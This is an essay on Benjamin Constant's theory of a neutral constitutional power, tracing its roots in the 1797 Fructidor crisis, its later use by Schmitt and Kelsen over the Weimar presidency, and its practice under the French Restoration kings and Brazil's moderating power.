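# Neutral power in Constant and Schmitt, and whether a guardian with real power can be impartial

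## What is a neutral power, and why would a constitution need one?

A neutral power (*pouvoir neutre*) is an authority that stands outside the legislature, the government and the courts and acts only to stop them from damaging one another. The Swiss-born French writer and politician Benjamin Constant set out the idea in 1814 and 1815, giving the role to a king who reigns without governing. A century later the German jurist Carl Schmitt gave it to an elected president, and the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen answered that the president's neutrality was a fiction. Their dispute concerns a practical problem that France had faced in 1797.

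Two years before that, the French had adopted a constitution that strictly split the state between a legislature of two houses, the Council of Five Hundred and the Council of Elders, and an executive of five men, the Directory. Under the text in Geneacaux's *Constitution 5 fructidor an III*, the legislature could not exercise executive power even through delegates, and the Directory could not bring troops within six myriametres (60 kilometres) of the Councils without their permission. The Councils elected the Directors, made the laws and controlled the money. The Directors appointed the ministers and ran the army and foreign affairs, but they could not block a law or dissolve the Councils. Burgess (2017), in *Parliamentary Innovation and Experimentation in the Legislative Councils of the Directory*, calls the lack of any way to break a deadlock a "catastrophic oversight".

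The deadlock came with the elections of spring 1797, when royalist candidates won in 62 of 98 departments. The Councils chose royalists as their presidents and pressed the Directors to replace several ministers. Three of the five Directors refused. In July they dismissed three ministers close to the royalists and kept the ones the royalists most wanted gone. The Councils considered impeaching the three Directors but did not. On 4 September the three sent troops into the Tuileries palace, where the Councils met, arrested 53 deputies and a fellow Director, and annulled the elections in 49 departments, which left 177 of the 750 seats empty. A hand-picked quorum of deputies then met with soldiers watching and legalized these measures retroactively.

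Five days later the Directory issued a proclamation, which the Center for History and New Media's *Rise of the Right Leading to the Coup of 18 Fructidor* reprints. The Directory told the French that they had entrusted their constitution chiefly to the legislature and the executive, that a royalist plot had threatened this trust, and that nobody wanted change, only that everything should "return to its place". So the winners described themselves as the constitution's keepers. Historians still disagree about how serious the danger was. The Center describes a right-wing majority in the new Councils, while Burgess takes the 177 lost seats as a sign that the royalists were far from a majority. That count can't settle the matter, since the Directors annulled results for whole departments, not individual deputies. Either way, the men who judged the threat had their own power at stake.

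The voters might have ended the quarrel lawfully at the next year's elections, if either side had been willing to wait. Letting the Directors dissolve the Councils, or the Councils dismiss the Directors, would have made one party to the quarrel its judge. In the *Cours de politique constitutionnelle*, a collection of his constitutional writings, Constant imagines an assembly that refuses to pass any law and a government that has no right to dissolve it. If the constitution provides no way out, he writes, the deadlock will end in force. He wanted someone who belonged to neither side to have a lawful way to end such a deadlock. But anyone with the power to dissolve a parliament or dismiss a government may be tempted to use it to rule.

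### Offices and devices

The separation of powers is the doctrine that different people or bodies should make the law, carry it out and apply it to particular cases. Constant called those who do these tasks the active powers, to distinguish them from the neutral one. In practice, most constitutions let the powers interfere with one another in a few ways. A veto, for example, is the right to refuse a law that the legislature has passed. An absolute veto blocks the law, while a suspensive veto only delays it. Dissolution ends a parliament's term early and requires a new election.

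A head of state represents the state as a whole, and a head of government directs its policy. In Britain these are the monarch and the prime minister, while the American president is both. Where different people hold the two offices, ministers, never the monarch or president, answer for what the state does. This rule is called ministerial responsibility, and it usually works through the countersignature. The head of state's order has no force until a minister also signs it and takes responsibility for it.

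In a constitutional monarchy, the crown has to work through other institutions. Constant took England as his model, and his description of it in the *Cours de politique constitutionnelle* also serves as a definition. No law passes without parliament, no executive act takes effect without a minister's signature, and only independent courts give judgment. In an absolute monarchy, the king can make laws, take executive action and give judgment himself.

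Writers in the later debate also use two wider terms. The guardian of the constitution is the body that makes the final decision when someone threatens the constitution or disputes its meaning. An arbiter is anyone or anything with the power to settle a conflict between others, such as a king, president, court or machine.

### France from the Convention to the Hundred Days

Constant wrote after a quarter of a century in which France had tried most forms of government. According to the World History Encyclopedia's *French Directory*, the monarchy fell in August 1792 and France had no working constitution until August 1795. In between, an elected assembly, the National Convention, governed through its own committees. Under the Convention, Robespierre and the Jacobins conducted the Terror until their fall in July 1794. Constant saw the Convention as an assembly holding authority that belonged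 in neutral hands. The Directory took office in November 1795 and went through four coups, the last of which, on 9 and 10 November 1799, brought Napoleon Bonaparte to power, first as consul and from 1804 as emperor. When Napoleon fell in 1814, Louis XVIII, a brother of the king whom the Convention had executed, took the throne and granted a constitution known as the Charter. Napoleon returned from exile in March 1815, beginning the period called the Hundred Days, and asked Constant to draft a more liberal constitution. It appeared on 22 April, but Napoleon was defeated at Waterloo on 18 June and Louis returned. By then there were few republicans. According to *La question constitutionnelle en 1814-1815* (1986), nearly everyone accepted a dynasty, but they disagreed about which one should rule and by what right.

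### The Weimar Republic and its president

Germany became a republic after its defeat in 1918, and a national assembly in Weimar gave it a constitution in August 1919. The constitution created a parliament, the Reichstag, elected by proportional representation, and a head of state, the Reich president. The first president was Friedrich Ebert, a social democrat. Paul von Hindenburg, a retired field marshal, won the office in 1925 and again in 1932. Vinx writes in *The Guardian of the Constitution* that from 1930 on, the parties in the Reichstag could not form a majority behind any government, so chancellors ruled by the president's emergency decrees. In January 1933 Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor.

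The later argument depends on the following articles. The English translation comes from the Constitute Project's *Germany (Prussia) 1919* (1919), whose translator calls the Reich president the "Imperial President".

| Article | What it provided |
|---|---|
| 25 | The president can dissolve the Reichstag. A new election follows within sixty days. |
| 41 | The whole German people elects the president. Any German aged 35 or over may stand. |
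| 42 | The president swears before the Reichstag to uphold the constitution and the laws and to "practise justice towards every one". |
| 43 | The term is seven years, and re-election is possible. Two thirds of the Reichstag can put the president's removal to a popular vote. If the voters refuse, their vote counts as a re-election and the Reichstag is out. |
| 48 | The president can use the armed forces to make a Land (a state of the federation) do its legal duty. When public safety is seriously disturbed or threatened, the president can take "the necessary measures", with troops if need be, and suspend seven basic rights for a time. The president must tell the Reichstag at once and revoke the measures if it so demands. |
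| 50 | Every presidential order needs the signature of the chancellor or a minister, who thereby takes responsibility for it. |
| 53 | The president appoints and dismisses the chancellor and, on the chancellor's proposal, the ministers. |
| 54 | The chancellor and the ministers need the confidence of the Reichstag. Any of them must resign if it votes to withdraw that confidence. |

The president could dissolve parliament "only once upon the same ground" (Constitute Project wording), but the article did not specify who would decide whether two grounds were the same. The seven rights that could be suspended included personal liberty, free expression, assembly and property.

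The Reich president could dissolve the legislature, which the French Directors could not. Nearly every one of his powers had a check, but the checks were weaker when the articles were used together. The Reichstag could cancel an emergency decree, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag, and up to sixty days might then pass before voters elected another. The minister who had to countersign the decree was either the chancellor, whom the president had picked and could dismiss, or one of the chancellor's nominees.

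Another provision, Article 74, comes closer to Constant's picture of a power that only unblocks the others. If the Reichsrat, the chamber of the state governments, vetoed a bill and could not reach agreement with the Reichstag, the president could leave the decision to a popular vote.

### Constant, Schmitt and Kelsen

Constant (1767–1830) took part in the conflicts he wrote about. He backed the coup of 1797 and sat in one of Napoleon's assemblies until Napoleon forced him out in 1802. The Online Library of Liberty's *Constant's Political Thought* describes him as Napoleon's "implacable enemy" from then until 1815, when he accepted a seat on the emperor's council of state and wrote the constitution nicknamed the "Benjamine".

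Schmitt (1888–1985) taught constitutional law in Bonn and Berlin. In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), he argued that the Reich president, rather than a court, should have the final say on the constitution. After 1933 he sided with the Nazis. He defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence, until rivals drove him from his position of power in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* calls him "obstinately unrepentant" after the war. Scholars still argue over whether his Weimar writings already tended toward Nazism.

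Kelsen (1881–1973) helped to draft the Austrian constitution of 1920 and sat on the constitutional court it created, one of the first with power to strike down statutes. In 1929 he published the classic case for such courts, and he lost his own seat because of a constitutional reform that year. In 1931 he replied to Schmitt's book with "Who Ought to Be the Guardian of the Constitution?".

### What "neutral" can mean

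All three men write about neutrality, and Schmitt listed its varieties. The argument only requires distinguishing between an arbiter's stake in the conflict, how the arbiter got the position, and the effect of the arbiter's actions.

An arbiter without a stake gains nothing from a win by either side. A judge who owns shares in one of the two companies before the court does have a stake. Constant's king is supposed to have none in which side wins, but he is not indifferent. According to the *Cours de politique constitutionnelle*, he has every interest in keeping the balance between the powers and, properly understood, no interest in seeing one overthrow another. His neutrality therefore depends on his seeing his own interest clearly.

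How an arbiter gets the office is a separate question from whether he has a stake in the dispute. No party chooses a hereditary king, since he takes the throne by birth. Drawing lots also prevents parties from choosing, and the Directory used it to decide which of its members had to retire each year. When the lot fell on Étienne-François Letourneur in 1797, nobody could blame a faction, but the Councils then elected a royalist in his place. Constant's example of getting this wrong was Rome, where the patricians had their dictators and the plebeians their tribunes, and each side's safeguard became a weapon against the other. An arbiter whom no side chose may still have a stake, as a hereditary king does if he detests his parliament.

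In the remaining sense, neutrality depends only on whether the arbiter's decision leaves one side better off. In July 1932 a decree under Article 48 removed the government of Prussia, the largest German state. The official reason was to restore public safety after street fighting between Nazis, communists and police. The decree took Prussia's administration from the social democrats and their allies and gave it to the conservative chancellor. Vinx thinks this was its real purpose, but the effect would have been the same if Hindenburg had believed the official reason.

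A neutral power also affects the outcome when it declines to act. If France had had one in July 1797 and it had done nothing, the three Directors would have kept the ministers whom the Councils wanted out, at least until the next elections.

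## How was Constant's neutral power supposed to work?

Constant explained the neutral power by comparing the legislature, the executive and the courts to three springs, each of which has to do its part in moving the whole. When the springs slip out of place, they cross, collide and block one another, and some force has to put them back. That force can't lie in one of the three, because whoever controlled that spring would use the force to destroy the other two. It has to come from outside and be neutral "in some sort", so that it can act wherever something has gone wrong and repair the damage without being hostile to anyone.

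Constant published this passage twice, almost word for word. It first appeared in *Réflexions sur les constitutions* on 24 May 1814, eleven days before Louis XVIII granted the Charter. Vincent (2015), in *Benjamin Constant and Constitutionalism*, thinks that was probably too late to influence the king's advisers. It appeared again in *Principes de politique* in May 1815, where Constant defended the constitution he had just written for Napoleon. He left the *Principes* out of his collected edition of 1818 to 1820. Édouard Laboulaye, who restored it in his 1861 edition of the *Cours de politique constitutionnelle*, guessed that Constant had feared displeasing the Bonapartists in the opposition.

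Constant's new element is the separation of the king's power from the government's. In 1814 he counted five powers: royal, executive, representative, judicial and municipal. In 1815 he kept the total at five by dropping the municipal power and splitting the representative one between a hereditary chamber, which represented duration, and an elected chamber, which represented opinion. In 1814 he called the distinction between royal and executive power "perhaps" the key to all political organization, and in 1815 he left out the "perhaps". His evidence is ministerial responsibility. Under the constitution, ministers in certain cases can't use the king's orders as an excuse. That would be absurd and unjust if they were blind tools, so they must have some power of their own, even though the king appoints them.

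The comparison with springs leaves out the problem of deciding which power is at fault. A clockmaker can see which part has slipped, but in the summer of 1797 the Councils and the Directors each thought the other had overstepped. In 1814 Constant came closer to admitting that someone has to judge, when he added a comparison with the courts. When citizens harm one another, a neutral authority separates them, rules on their claims and protects each from the other. The king does the same for the public powers, and so he is in a way "the judicial power of the other powers", in the words of the *Cours de politique constitutionnelle*. But a judge applies a law that existed before the quarrel, while Constant's king dismisses or dissolves an institution when he thinks it has become dangerous. Constant counts it as a merit that the king doesn't have to prove anything.

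### The king's tools

The king corrects the executive by dismissing ministers. He needs no evidence of a fault, a crime or a guilty plan, and the dismissed ministers become ordinary citizens again. Constant prefers this to a trial because a minister who expects prosecution will be frightened and angry, and will defend his office to save himself. The Directors of 1797 fit this description fairly well, since the Councils could impeach them but not dismiss them.

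The king can't do the ministers' work. They propose bills in their own names, and if none of them is willing to act, the king can't lawfully force one to or act alone. The exception is appointments, which Constant writes that the monarch decides by himself.

In 1815 Constant devoted a chapter to dissolution, the neutral power's tool against the elected chamber. He thought that lawmakers will make too many laws, just as men sent to arrest vagabonds on the highways are tempted to pick quarrels with every traveller. He argued that rules of procedure can't restrain an assembly, because the majority that adopted them can drop them. A sensible majority can't restrain it either, since a small, united minority that attacks, frightens and argues by turns will eventually dominate it. He said that fewer than a hundred members of the Legislative Assembly of 1791 wanted to overthrow the throne, yet events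 pushed the whole body that way throughout. By his count, three quarters of the Convention were horrified by the crimes of the republic's first days, but the few who had committed them soon controlled the rest. He gave no source for these figures, though he had lived through the period.

The king can dismiss the deputies but can't choose their successors. Constant calls dissolution an appeal to the people's rights, provided the elections are free. In his review *Compte-rendu des Principes de politique*, written for the journal *Le Censeur* while Napoleon was back on the throne, Charles Comte agreed that a parliamentary government needs this power. But he warned that unless the constitution forces the prince to call a new assembly as soon as he has dissolved the old one, the prince can govern without any. He would raise taxes and troops by decree, his own agents would judge complaints about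 the taxes, and special courts would judge anyone who resisted.

Constant could reply that a prince who holds no election hasn't used the power Constant describes, because its purpose is to appeal to the voters. That is a fair account of the doctrine, but it leaves open who would stop the prince. Comte's answer was that independent courts should decide every dispute about taxes, conscription and resistance. Constant wanted independent courts too, but in his scheme they can only try a minister for an ordinary crime. They can't act against the king, whose person is inviolable.

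The veto works on single laws, and Constant wanted it absolute. His example is a decree of 1792 against priests, which Louis XVI could only delay. The king's opponents didn't have to defend the decree. They could say that the priests were stirring up France today and that the king refused to restrain them for two years. If the king could have refused outright, Constant argues, the debate would have been about whether the law was good, and its injustice would have been easy to show. This seems optimistic, since deputies who believed they faced an emergency would hardly have calmed down because the king could block them for good. Constant himself says that frequent vetoes irritate an assembly without disarming it.

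Constant has another argument for the veto, which fits badly with the rest of his theory. He writes that legislators only have to want something, while those who carry out the laws discover what is possible. He argues that an authority forced to enforce a law it disapproves of will do it badly and lose respect, so it should be able to reject the law. But by his own account, the ministers enforce the laws, not the king. If practical experience of government justifies the veto, a king who vetoes a law is taking the executive's side against the legislature. The most one can say for the king's neutrality here is that he can only keep the old law in force, not write a new one.

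Elections cannot renew the hereditary chamber, so the king changes its direction by appointing as many new peers as he likes. Without that right, Constant thought, the peers would become an aristocracy whose resistance nothing could overcome. Comte asked whether the same reasoning didn't also require a right to create an unlimited number of kings, to overcome royal resistance to the assemblies. He also claimed, too sweepingly, that nobody could find a single case of an upper house resisting against the national interest. But his question about kings points to a real gap in the system, which provides a way round a stubborn chamber of peers, a stubborn elected chamber or a bad ministry, but not round an absolute veto. Constant conceded in a note that his article on the peers exposed him to very serious objections, and according to Várela Suanzes (1991), in *La monarquía en el pensamiento de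 Benjamín Constant*, he ended by opposing an aristocratic chamber altogether.

The king can pardon people the courts have convicted. Opponents of pardons had argued that if a law is just, nobody should be able to stop its execution, and if it is unjust, the legislature should change it. Constant answers that this would hold only if there were a separate law for every act. Laws are general and acts vary without end, so a just law can still do injustice in a particular case. He adds that people invent substitutes where the constitution allows no pardons. France's highest court, for example, used to search harsh judgments for tiny formal errors so that it could annul them. A pardon can only make things easier for the convicted person. The king can't convict someone the judges have acquitted, and although he appoints the judges, he can't remove them. Constant tells readers who are moved by the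 picture of old French kings giving judgment under an oak that the same scene in his own day would violate every principle.

He also let the king decide on war and peace, so long as no treaty affected the rights of citizens inside the country. It's hard to see how this helps the king restore the other powers to their proper roles. Comte objected that France knew from experience what disasters could follow when one individual held "the terrible right of war". Constant had argued that a head of state must be able to defend the country, and that he could always provoke a neighbour into attacking. Comte replied that the prince could provoke a neighbour only through ministers, whom the assembly could hold responsible. Ministerial responsibility is Constant's own principle, and Comte applies it more consistently here than Constant does.

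### Florence, Carthage and Rome

Constant took the main restriction on the king from a bad example. Medieval Florence had the balìa, an extraordinary council improvised by the city and given every power, including the power to remove anyone from office. It could take authority from people only by ruining them, so it executed them, imprisoned them and took their property. It threw Florence into anarchy and then became the chief instrument of the Medici family's rule. Constant also cites the Cretans, who had a kind of legal insurrection that deposed all the magistrates at once, and an Athenian law that let any citizen kill an official who attacked the republic's liberty. In all these places anyone could seize the right to remove the rulers, and the man who seized it wanted to be a tyrant himself.

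So the constitution needs a power that does what was useful in the balìa and can never do what was dangerous. It must be unable to condemn, imprison, dispossess or banish. It may only take power away from men or assemblies who can no longer hold it safely. Its holder also may not act in place of the other powers.

The king's power to dissolve the legislature is probably the strongest part of the theory, because it gives the losers less to fear. In September 1797 the winning side arrested deputies. If a king had dissolved the Councils instead, the same men would have lost their seats and stood for election again, which would not have been worth fighting a civil war to prevent.

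Constant uses Carthage as a warning about checks that need further checks. The Carthaginians set up magistrates called suffetes to limit the aristocratic senate, then a tribunal of a hundred to restrain the suffetes, then a tribunal of five to contain the hundred. He quotes the philosopher Condillac's comment that they kept trying to curb one authority by creating another, which needed limiting just as much. Constant's theory offers a reason not to see the king as just another such tribunal, since each Carthaginian body could govern, while the king can only remove those who do. That reason holds only to the extent that removing people from power differs from governing.

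Besides Rome's dictators and tribunes, Constant discusses its lawmaking. The plebeians passed resolutions without the senate that bound the patricians, and the patricians in the senate passed decrees that bound the plebeians. Each side in turn used a power that belonged in neutral hands. This will always happen, he says, until the active powers give up that authority so that it can form a separate one. He doesn't explain why they would, and two parties that fear each other are unlikely to give up their strongest powers at the same moment. France avoided this problem because it already had a king, but the old monarchy had gathered every power in his person, so he had to give up governing to become neutral.

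In a footnote to the *Principes*, Constant describes how a king can lose his neutrality. People had always vaguely felt that kings were neutral, he writes, and so thought it safe to give them arbitrary power over citizens' liberty, a power they would never have given to ministers. But holding this power destroyed the impartiality that had been used to justify it. Either the ministers ended up using the power, or the king became a kind of minister himself, and a more dangerous one because nobody could hold him to account.

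### From an elected council to a hereditary king

Constant credited the distinction between king and government to Stanislas de Clermont-Tonnerre, a moderate royalist deputy of 1789. Clermont-Tonnerre had distinguished two powers in a monarch, an executive power with definite prerogatives and a royal power that rests on memories and religious traditions. He left both with the king, while Constant left the king only the royal power and gave the executive power to the ministers.

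Constant's other source was the abbé Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, the leading constitutional theorist of the Revolution, who had sought a body above the ordinary powers. Sieyès proposed a constitutional jury to check whether laws agreed with the constitution and, under the Consulate, a college of "conservators" to appoint the consuls and other high officials. Várela Suanzes quotes a late tribute in which Constant praised Sieyès for insisting that the chief at the top "should choose but not govern". That description fits the college, while the jury is closer to the constitutional court that Kelsen later defended. Sieyès therefore anticipated both later rivals for the role of guardian, the court and the head of state.

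Constant's first version of the neutral power, Vincent reports, was a council whose members voters would elect for life. It appears in a book Constant worked on between 1798 and 1807 about whether a large country could have a republican constitution. He abandoned the book, and the surviving *Fragments* were not published until 1991. In 1814 he gave the role to a hereditary monarch instead. Vincent thinks Constant was adjusting to circumstances and that his principles stayed the same. Constant said much the same about himself, writing in 1820 that one has to start from where one is and that liberty is possible under any form of government. Travers (2004), in *Constant et Chateaubriand, deux défenses de la Monarchie*, quotes him as saying that a constitutional monarchy differs from a republic in form and from an absolute monarchy in substance.

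That may be true for most purposes, but it's less convincing about the neutral power, because by 1815 Constant himself was arguing that a republic couldn't have one that worked. A republican head of state, Constant says, has asked for his post, so he has no claim to indulgence when he makes mistakes. His authority is the most precious thing he has to defend, and an attack on his ministers, who are men like him, is an attack on it. If the constitution made him inviolable and left the work to ministers, people would soon wonder what he was for. Constant imagines the constitution of 1795 with an inviolable Directory and an energetic ministry, and doubts that the French would have put up for long with five idle directors behind six ministers who did all the work. And when a popular minister resigned on a point of conscience, the public would want him in the Directory instead. A king doesn't have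 this problem, because the throne isn't filled by election.

Much of this argument does not apply to the council in the *Fragments*. Constant directs it at a power that is "renewed periodically", whereas the council's members sit for life and need not worry about re-election. But they once competed for their seats and probably have old friends and enemies in the assembly, and every death opens a place for some ambitious minister. A king has no such party ties. Constant also thought that a king's prestige gave people a reason to leave him alone that five elected men could never give them.

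But the council had two advantages that the king lacks. Its members were chosen for their judgment, whereas a dynasty brings what Constant calls the risk of "all the chances of the succession". A member with a grudge against the assembly would also have to persuade his colleagues before dissolving it, while a king with the same grudge could dissolve it without persuading anyone. Constant doesn't weigh this loss in his chapter on royal power.

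### Why would the king stay neutral?

Constant's case for the king starts from rank. The king is "a being apart", above differences of opinion, and he can never fall back into the common condition. So he doesn't feel the passions of ordinary citizens, or the anxiety of officials who know they will soon be ordinary citizens again. His position is secure beyond his own lifetime because his family inherits his dignity. Inviolability lets him keep that dignity out of politics, since he can abandon ministers who get into trouble and lose nothing. Such a secure position should make him calm. Constant also argues that the king has an interest in keeping the balance.

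Each of these steps supports less than Constant needs. A king has no higher office to seek, but he can still want more power than he has, and in 1814 the French king's brother had been an absolute monarch within living memory. Constant answers that unlimited power is bad for the prince himself, because it is precarious and leads him astray. But this argument is about the long run, so it can restrain a king only if he looks beyond his immediate conflict with an obstinate assembly.

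The king's inviolability also both helps and hurts Constant's case. Constant says that the nation's gratitude goes to the monarch when the ministers he chose do well. The king therefore has something to gain from their success and little to lose by dismissing them, so he would choose ministers carefully but be loyal to none of them. This helps Constant, because such a king won't cling to a failing ministry. But he can also try out a policy through his ministers without risk to himself, and let them answer for it.

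Constant praises the king, but in one place he also calls for a safeguard against him. People do not always follow their interest properly understood, he says, so the constitution must prevent the head of state from acting in place of the other powers. Argüello (2024), in *Poder neutral y moderador liberal y teoría constitucional medieval*, criticizes Constant by comparing him with sixteenth-century English lawyers, who gave the king a natural body that fell ill and died and a political body that could neither die nor fail. In Argüello's view, Constant kept only the political body. He believed that power which can be abused with impunity always will be, yet he exempted the neutral power from this rule and wrote of its holder that "he is not a man". This criticism captures the tone of Constant's praise very well, but it overlooks the safeguard, which would be pointless if the king couldn't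 go wrong.

The precaution stops a king from making laws, judging cases or issuing orders on his own, but he can still use his lawful powers for a bad purpose, such as dismissing one ministry after another because he dislikes their politics.

Napoleon, who was on the throne in May 1815, was an awkward test of Constant's theory. In 1814 Constant had written that the monarchy creates the neutral power in the person of a king "already surrounded by traditions and memories". That description didn't fit Napoleon, whose ancestors had never reigned. In the *Principes* the same sentence speaks only of "the head of state", which Constant says he means under whatever title. Yet elsewhere in the chapter he still relies on an office that passes down a family "from his ancestors to his descendants". On 19 March 1815 he had also compared Napoleon to Attila and Genghis Khan in a newspaper. Constant argued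 that the position makes the arbiter, so perhaps the person shouldn't matter. But Napoleon had the position without the history that was supposed to produce the calm.

### Is stopping the same as governing?

Várela Suanzes argues that the king's power is active, although Constant calls it neutral, because the king can dismiss ministers and dissolve the chamber at will, fill the upper house and veto any law. He can confine himself to reigning, but he can also impose his will on a ministry that has majority support. Várela Suanzes traces this to Constant's politics. Liberals of Constant's class feared both a return to the old regime and a democratic revolution like that of 1793, so they wanted a king too weak to restore the old regime but strong enough to prevent a revolution. If so, the king was neutral between institutions but not between political programmes. Appealing to the voters did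 little to change this, since Constant tied political rights to landed property.

Constant's defence would be that the right to prevent is different from the right to do. A king who dismisses a ministry still needs another one that can win votes in the chamber, because without a majority neither laws nor budgets pass. Constant accepted this, writing that no minister can stay in office against the majority unless he appeals to the people through new elections. On this view the king chooses who will decide a question but can't settle it himself. If he dismisses the ministers, the chamber's view tends to prevail, and if he dissolves the chamber, the voters decide.

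One of Constant's arguments against parliaments also counts against his neutral king. He rejected formal votes of no confidence in ministers, partly because they would cast blame on the king who had appointed them. He added that if an assembly uses a right to exclude obstinately enough, that right eventually becomes a right to appoint. Likewise, a monarch who rejects every ministry and bill except the kind he likes has chosen both without proposing anything. Constant's distinction holds for a king who steps in once in ten years and gives way after the election. It weakens each time the king uses these powers, and the constitution does not specify when he must stop.

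Constant's evidence that kings would in fact be restrained came from England, and it was weaker than he thought. He knew that the English king's neutrality existed more in fact than in law and that some royal prerogatives were incompatible with it. But according to Várela Suanzes, he missed how far practice had already moved. No monarch had refused a law since 1707. Parliament had been able to bring down governments by withdrawing its confidence since the fall of Walpole in 1742, and the king dissolved the Commons only on ministers' advice. The power to call new elections therefore lay largely with the government, one of the powers the king was supposed to keep in balance. Constant had said that this arrangement would let one power destroy the others. It didn't, apparently because the ministers had to face the voters afterwards. Constant could answer that he expected something like this,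 since he says that the direct action of monarchs weakens as civilization advances. But if the system runs well after the king has stopped using his prerogatives, it needed an outside force less than Constant's comparison of the powers to springs suggests.

Constant discussed an English case that critics took as proof that royal and ministerial power were not separate. The king had personally overruled his ministers and refused to let Catholics share the rights of his other subjects. Constant regretted the decision as a mistake of conscience, but insisted that the king had stayed within his role, because royal power preserves what exists while ministers propose what doesn't yet exist. He argued that if there had been no laws against Catholics, no king could have made a minister propose them. A king who wanted to repeal them, however, could have found a thousand men willing to do it just by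 changing his ministers.

The reply shows that the king can't introduce oppression alone, but not that he was neutral. The quarrel was about whether to keep the existing law, and one side wanted what, on Constant's account, the royal power exists to protect. For the Catholics it made no difference whether the king had governed or only blocked a change in the law. Parliament repealed the laws in 1829.

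## What happened when monarchs held such a power?

The French Charter of 1814 gave Louis XVIII most of the powers that Constant wanted a neutral king to have, and in 1816 he used the strongest of them, the power to dissolve the elected chamber. In August 1815, weeks after Waterloo, voters had elected a Chamber of Deputies in which about 350 of some 400 members were ultra-royalists, who wanted to punish the revolutionaries and bring back as much of the old order as they could. The king called it the *Chambre introuvable*, a chamber too good to be found. It soon turned on his ministers, led by the duc de Richelieu, for being too lenient. Against the king's wishes, the deputies insisted on exiling former members of the Convention who had voted for the death of Louis XVI and later rallied to Napoleon. They also resisted a plan to pay the state's debts by selling forests that had once belonged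 to the Church. The allies, whose troops still occupied part of France, wanted stability and their indemnity, and also pressed for a new chamber. Louis dissolved the chamber on 5 September 1816, and that autumn's elections gave the ministers a majority.

Constant's theory fits this case quite well. An assembly and a ministry could not work together, the king put the matter to the voters, and the losers kept their liberty and property. Louis also acted against people who wanted a stronger crown than he did. But he had picked the ministers and shared their policy. His order cut the Chamber to about 260 seats and raised the minimum age for deputies from 25 to 40. These changes restored the Charter's rules but also shut out some sitting members. His prefects also worked against the ultras in the departments. He settled a real conflict between two powers while supporting one of them. Because his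 side won, we don't know whether he would have accepted defeat.

His brother Charles X, who succeeded him in 1824, did lose. In August 1829 Charles appointed a ministry under the ultra-royalist prince de Polignac that had no majority. The following March the deputies voted by 221 to 181 for an address telling him that his government's views and the people's wishes no longer agreed. By then Charles had lost even moderate defenders of royal authority. According to Pertué (2014), in *Royer-Collard et la charte de 1814*, the address was drafted in part by Pierre-Paul Royer-Collard, a liberal conservative who had always rejected the idea that ministers should depend on a parliamentary majority.

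Charles X dissolved the Chamber in May, and the opposition came back with about 270 seats. On 25 July he signed four ordinances that suspended press freedom, dissolved the new Chamber before it had met, took the vote from part of the tiny electorate and called another election under the new rules. He relied on Article 14 of the Charter, which let the king issue the ordinances needed for the safety of the state. Paris rose, and the king's troops lost the city after three days of fighting. Charles abdicated on 2 August. The deputies gave the throne to his cousin Louis-Philippe and rewrote the article so that no king could suspend a law.

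Constant's doctrine allowed Charles to dissolve the chamber in May, even though he did so to save a ministry he liked. It did not allow the July ordinances, because the voters had by then rejected that ministry and Charles treated the result as a danger to the state. He was plainly a party to the conflict, yet he had everything Constant expected to keep a king calm, including inviolability, hereditary rank and ministers to take the blame.

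### Does a king who reigns also govern?

The journalist Adolphe Thiers argued in early 1830 that the king reigns but does not govern. François Guizot, the leading minister of the 1840s, held that the throne was not "an empty armchair". *A chave de toda a organização política* (Lynch, 2024) quotes Guizot as writing that the monarch should be an active and real part of the government.

Constant's position lies between theirs. On a strict reading of Thiers's rule, whoever leads the majority decides when to dismiss ministers and dissolve the chamber, and nobody outside the active powers can correct them. Under Guizot's view, the king keeps the power but acquires a stake in the policies he helps make. Louis-Philippe followed Guizot's view and stood by him for more than seven years. When protests against the government broke out in Paris in February 1848, the king dismissed Guizot and lost his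 throne the next day.

### Brazil's fourth power

Brazil wrote neutral power into its constitution as the "moderating power". Dom Pedro, the heir to the Portuguese throne, declared the country independent in 1822 and became Emperor Pedro I. In the constituent assembly of 1823, Lynch writes, many landowners from the north wanted a single strong chamber and an almost symbolic emperor. The court's advisers wanted a crown like the British or French one, and cited Constant to argue that every constitutional monarch could veto bills and dissolve the chamber of deputies. Pedro dissolved the assembly in November, saying that the deputies had broken their oath. His advisers then wrote the constitution, which he granted on 25 March 1824. The emperor and his advisers had been one side in the dispute over the crown's powers, and their constitution made him the arbiter.

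Article 98, which Schmitt cited a century later, calls the moderating power "the key to the whole political organization". It delegates this power to the emperor alone, as supreme head of the nation and its first representative, so that he can watch over the independence, balance and harmony of the other powers. Article 101 lists the specific actions he could take.

| The emperor's moderating powers | Constant's king |
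|---|---|
| Choose senators for life, each from a list of three elected candidates | Could create hereditary peers without limit |
| Approve or refuse bills, though two later legislatures could overcome a refusal | Had an absolute veto |
| Appoint and dismiss ministers freely | Had the same power |
| Dissolve the Chamber of Deputies when the salvation of the state required it, and call another at once | Could dissolve the elected chamber, with new elections |
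| Prolong or postpone parliament's sessions, and call extra ones | Could adjourn the chambers |
| Suspend judges after complaints against them | Appointed judges but could not remove them |
| Pardon convicts, reduce sentences and grant amnesties | Could pardon |
| Approve or suspend the resolutions of provincial councils | Had no such power |

On paper, the emperor was weaker than Constant's king in his dealings with parliament. Lynch considers the legal borrowing faithful and all its changes liberal, though the emperor's right to suspend judges fits that verdict poorly. The main departure from Constant is Article 102, which also made the emperor head of the executive, acting through his ministers. Constant saw the separation of king and government as the key to political organization, but in Brazil, as Lynch points out, the moderating power itself became the key. Continentino and Figueiredo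 (2026), in *Poder Moderador e Forças Armadas*, object that Constant would never have let the head of the executive hold the neutral power, because one power would then stand above all the others.

Lynch answers that the emperor received nothing that the Swedish, French, Dutch and Norwegian constitutions of the time did not also give their kings, under the heading of executive power. Even the French Charter made the king head of the executive, and Constant had to read his own distinction into it. But the division had a practical effect in Brazil, because ministers had to countersign executive acts, while moderating acts required no signature from them. The emperor had to consult a Council of State on moderating acts, but he appointed its ten members for life, did not have to follow their advice, and could change ministers without asking them. He could therefore direct the government through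 ministers who were responsible for its acts, then replace them by an act for which nobody was responsible. In 1824 the Carmelite friar known as Frei Caneca called the new power the "master key" of the nation's oppression. He joined a revolt in the northeast, and a firing squad shot him in January 1825.

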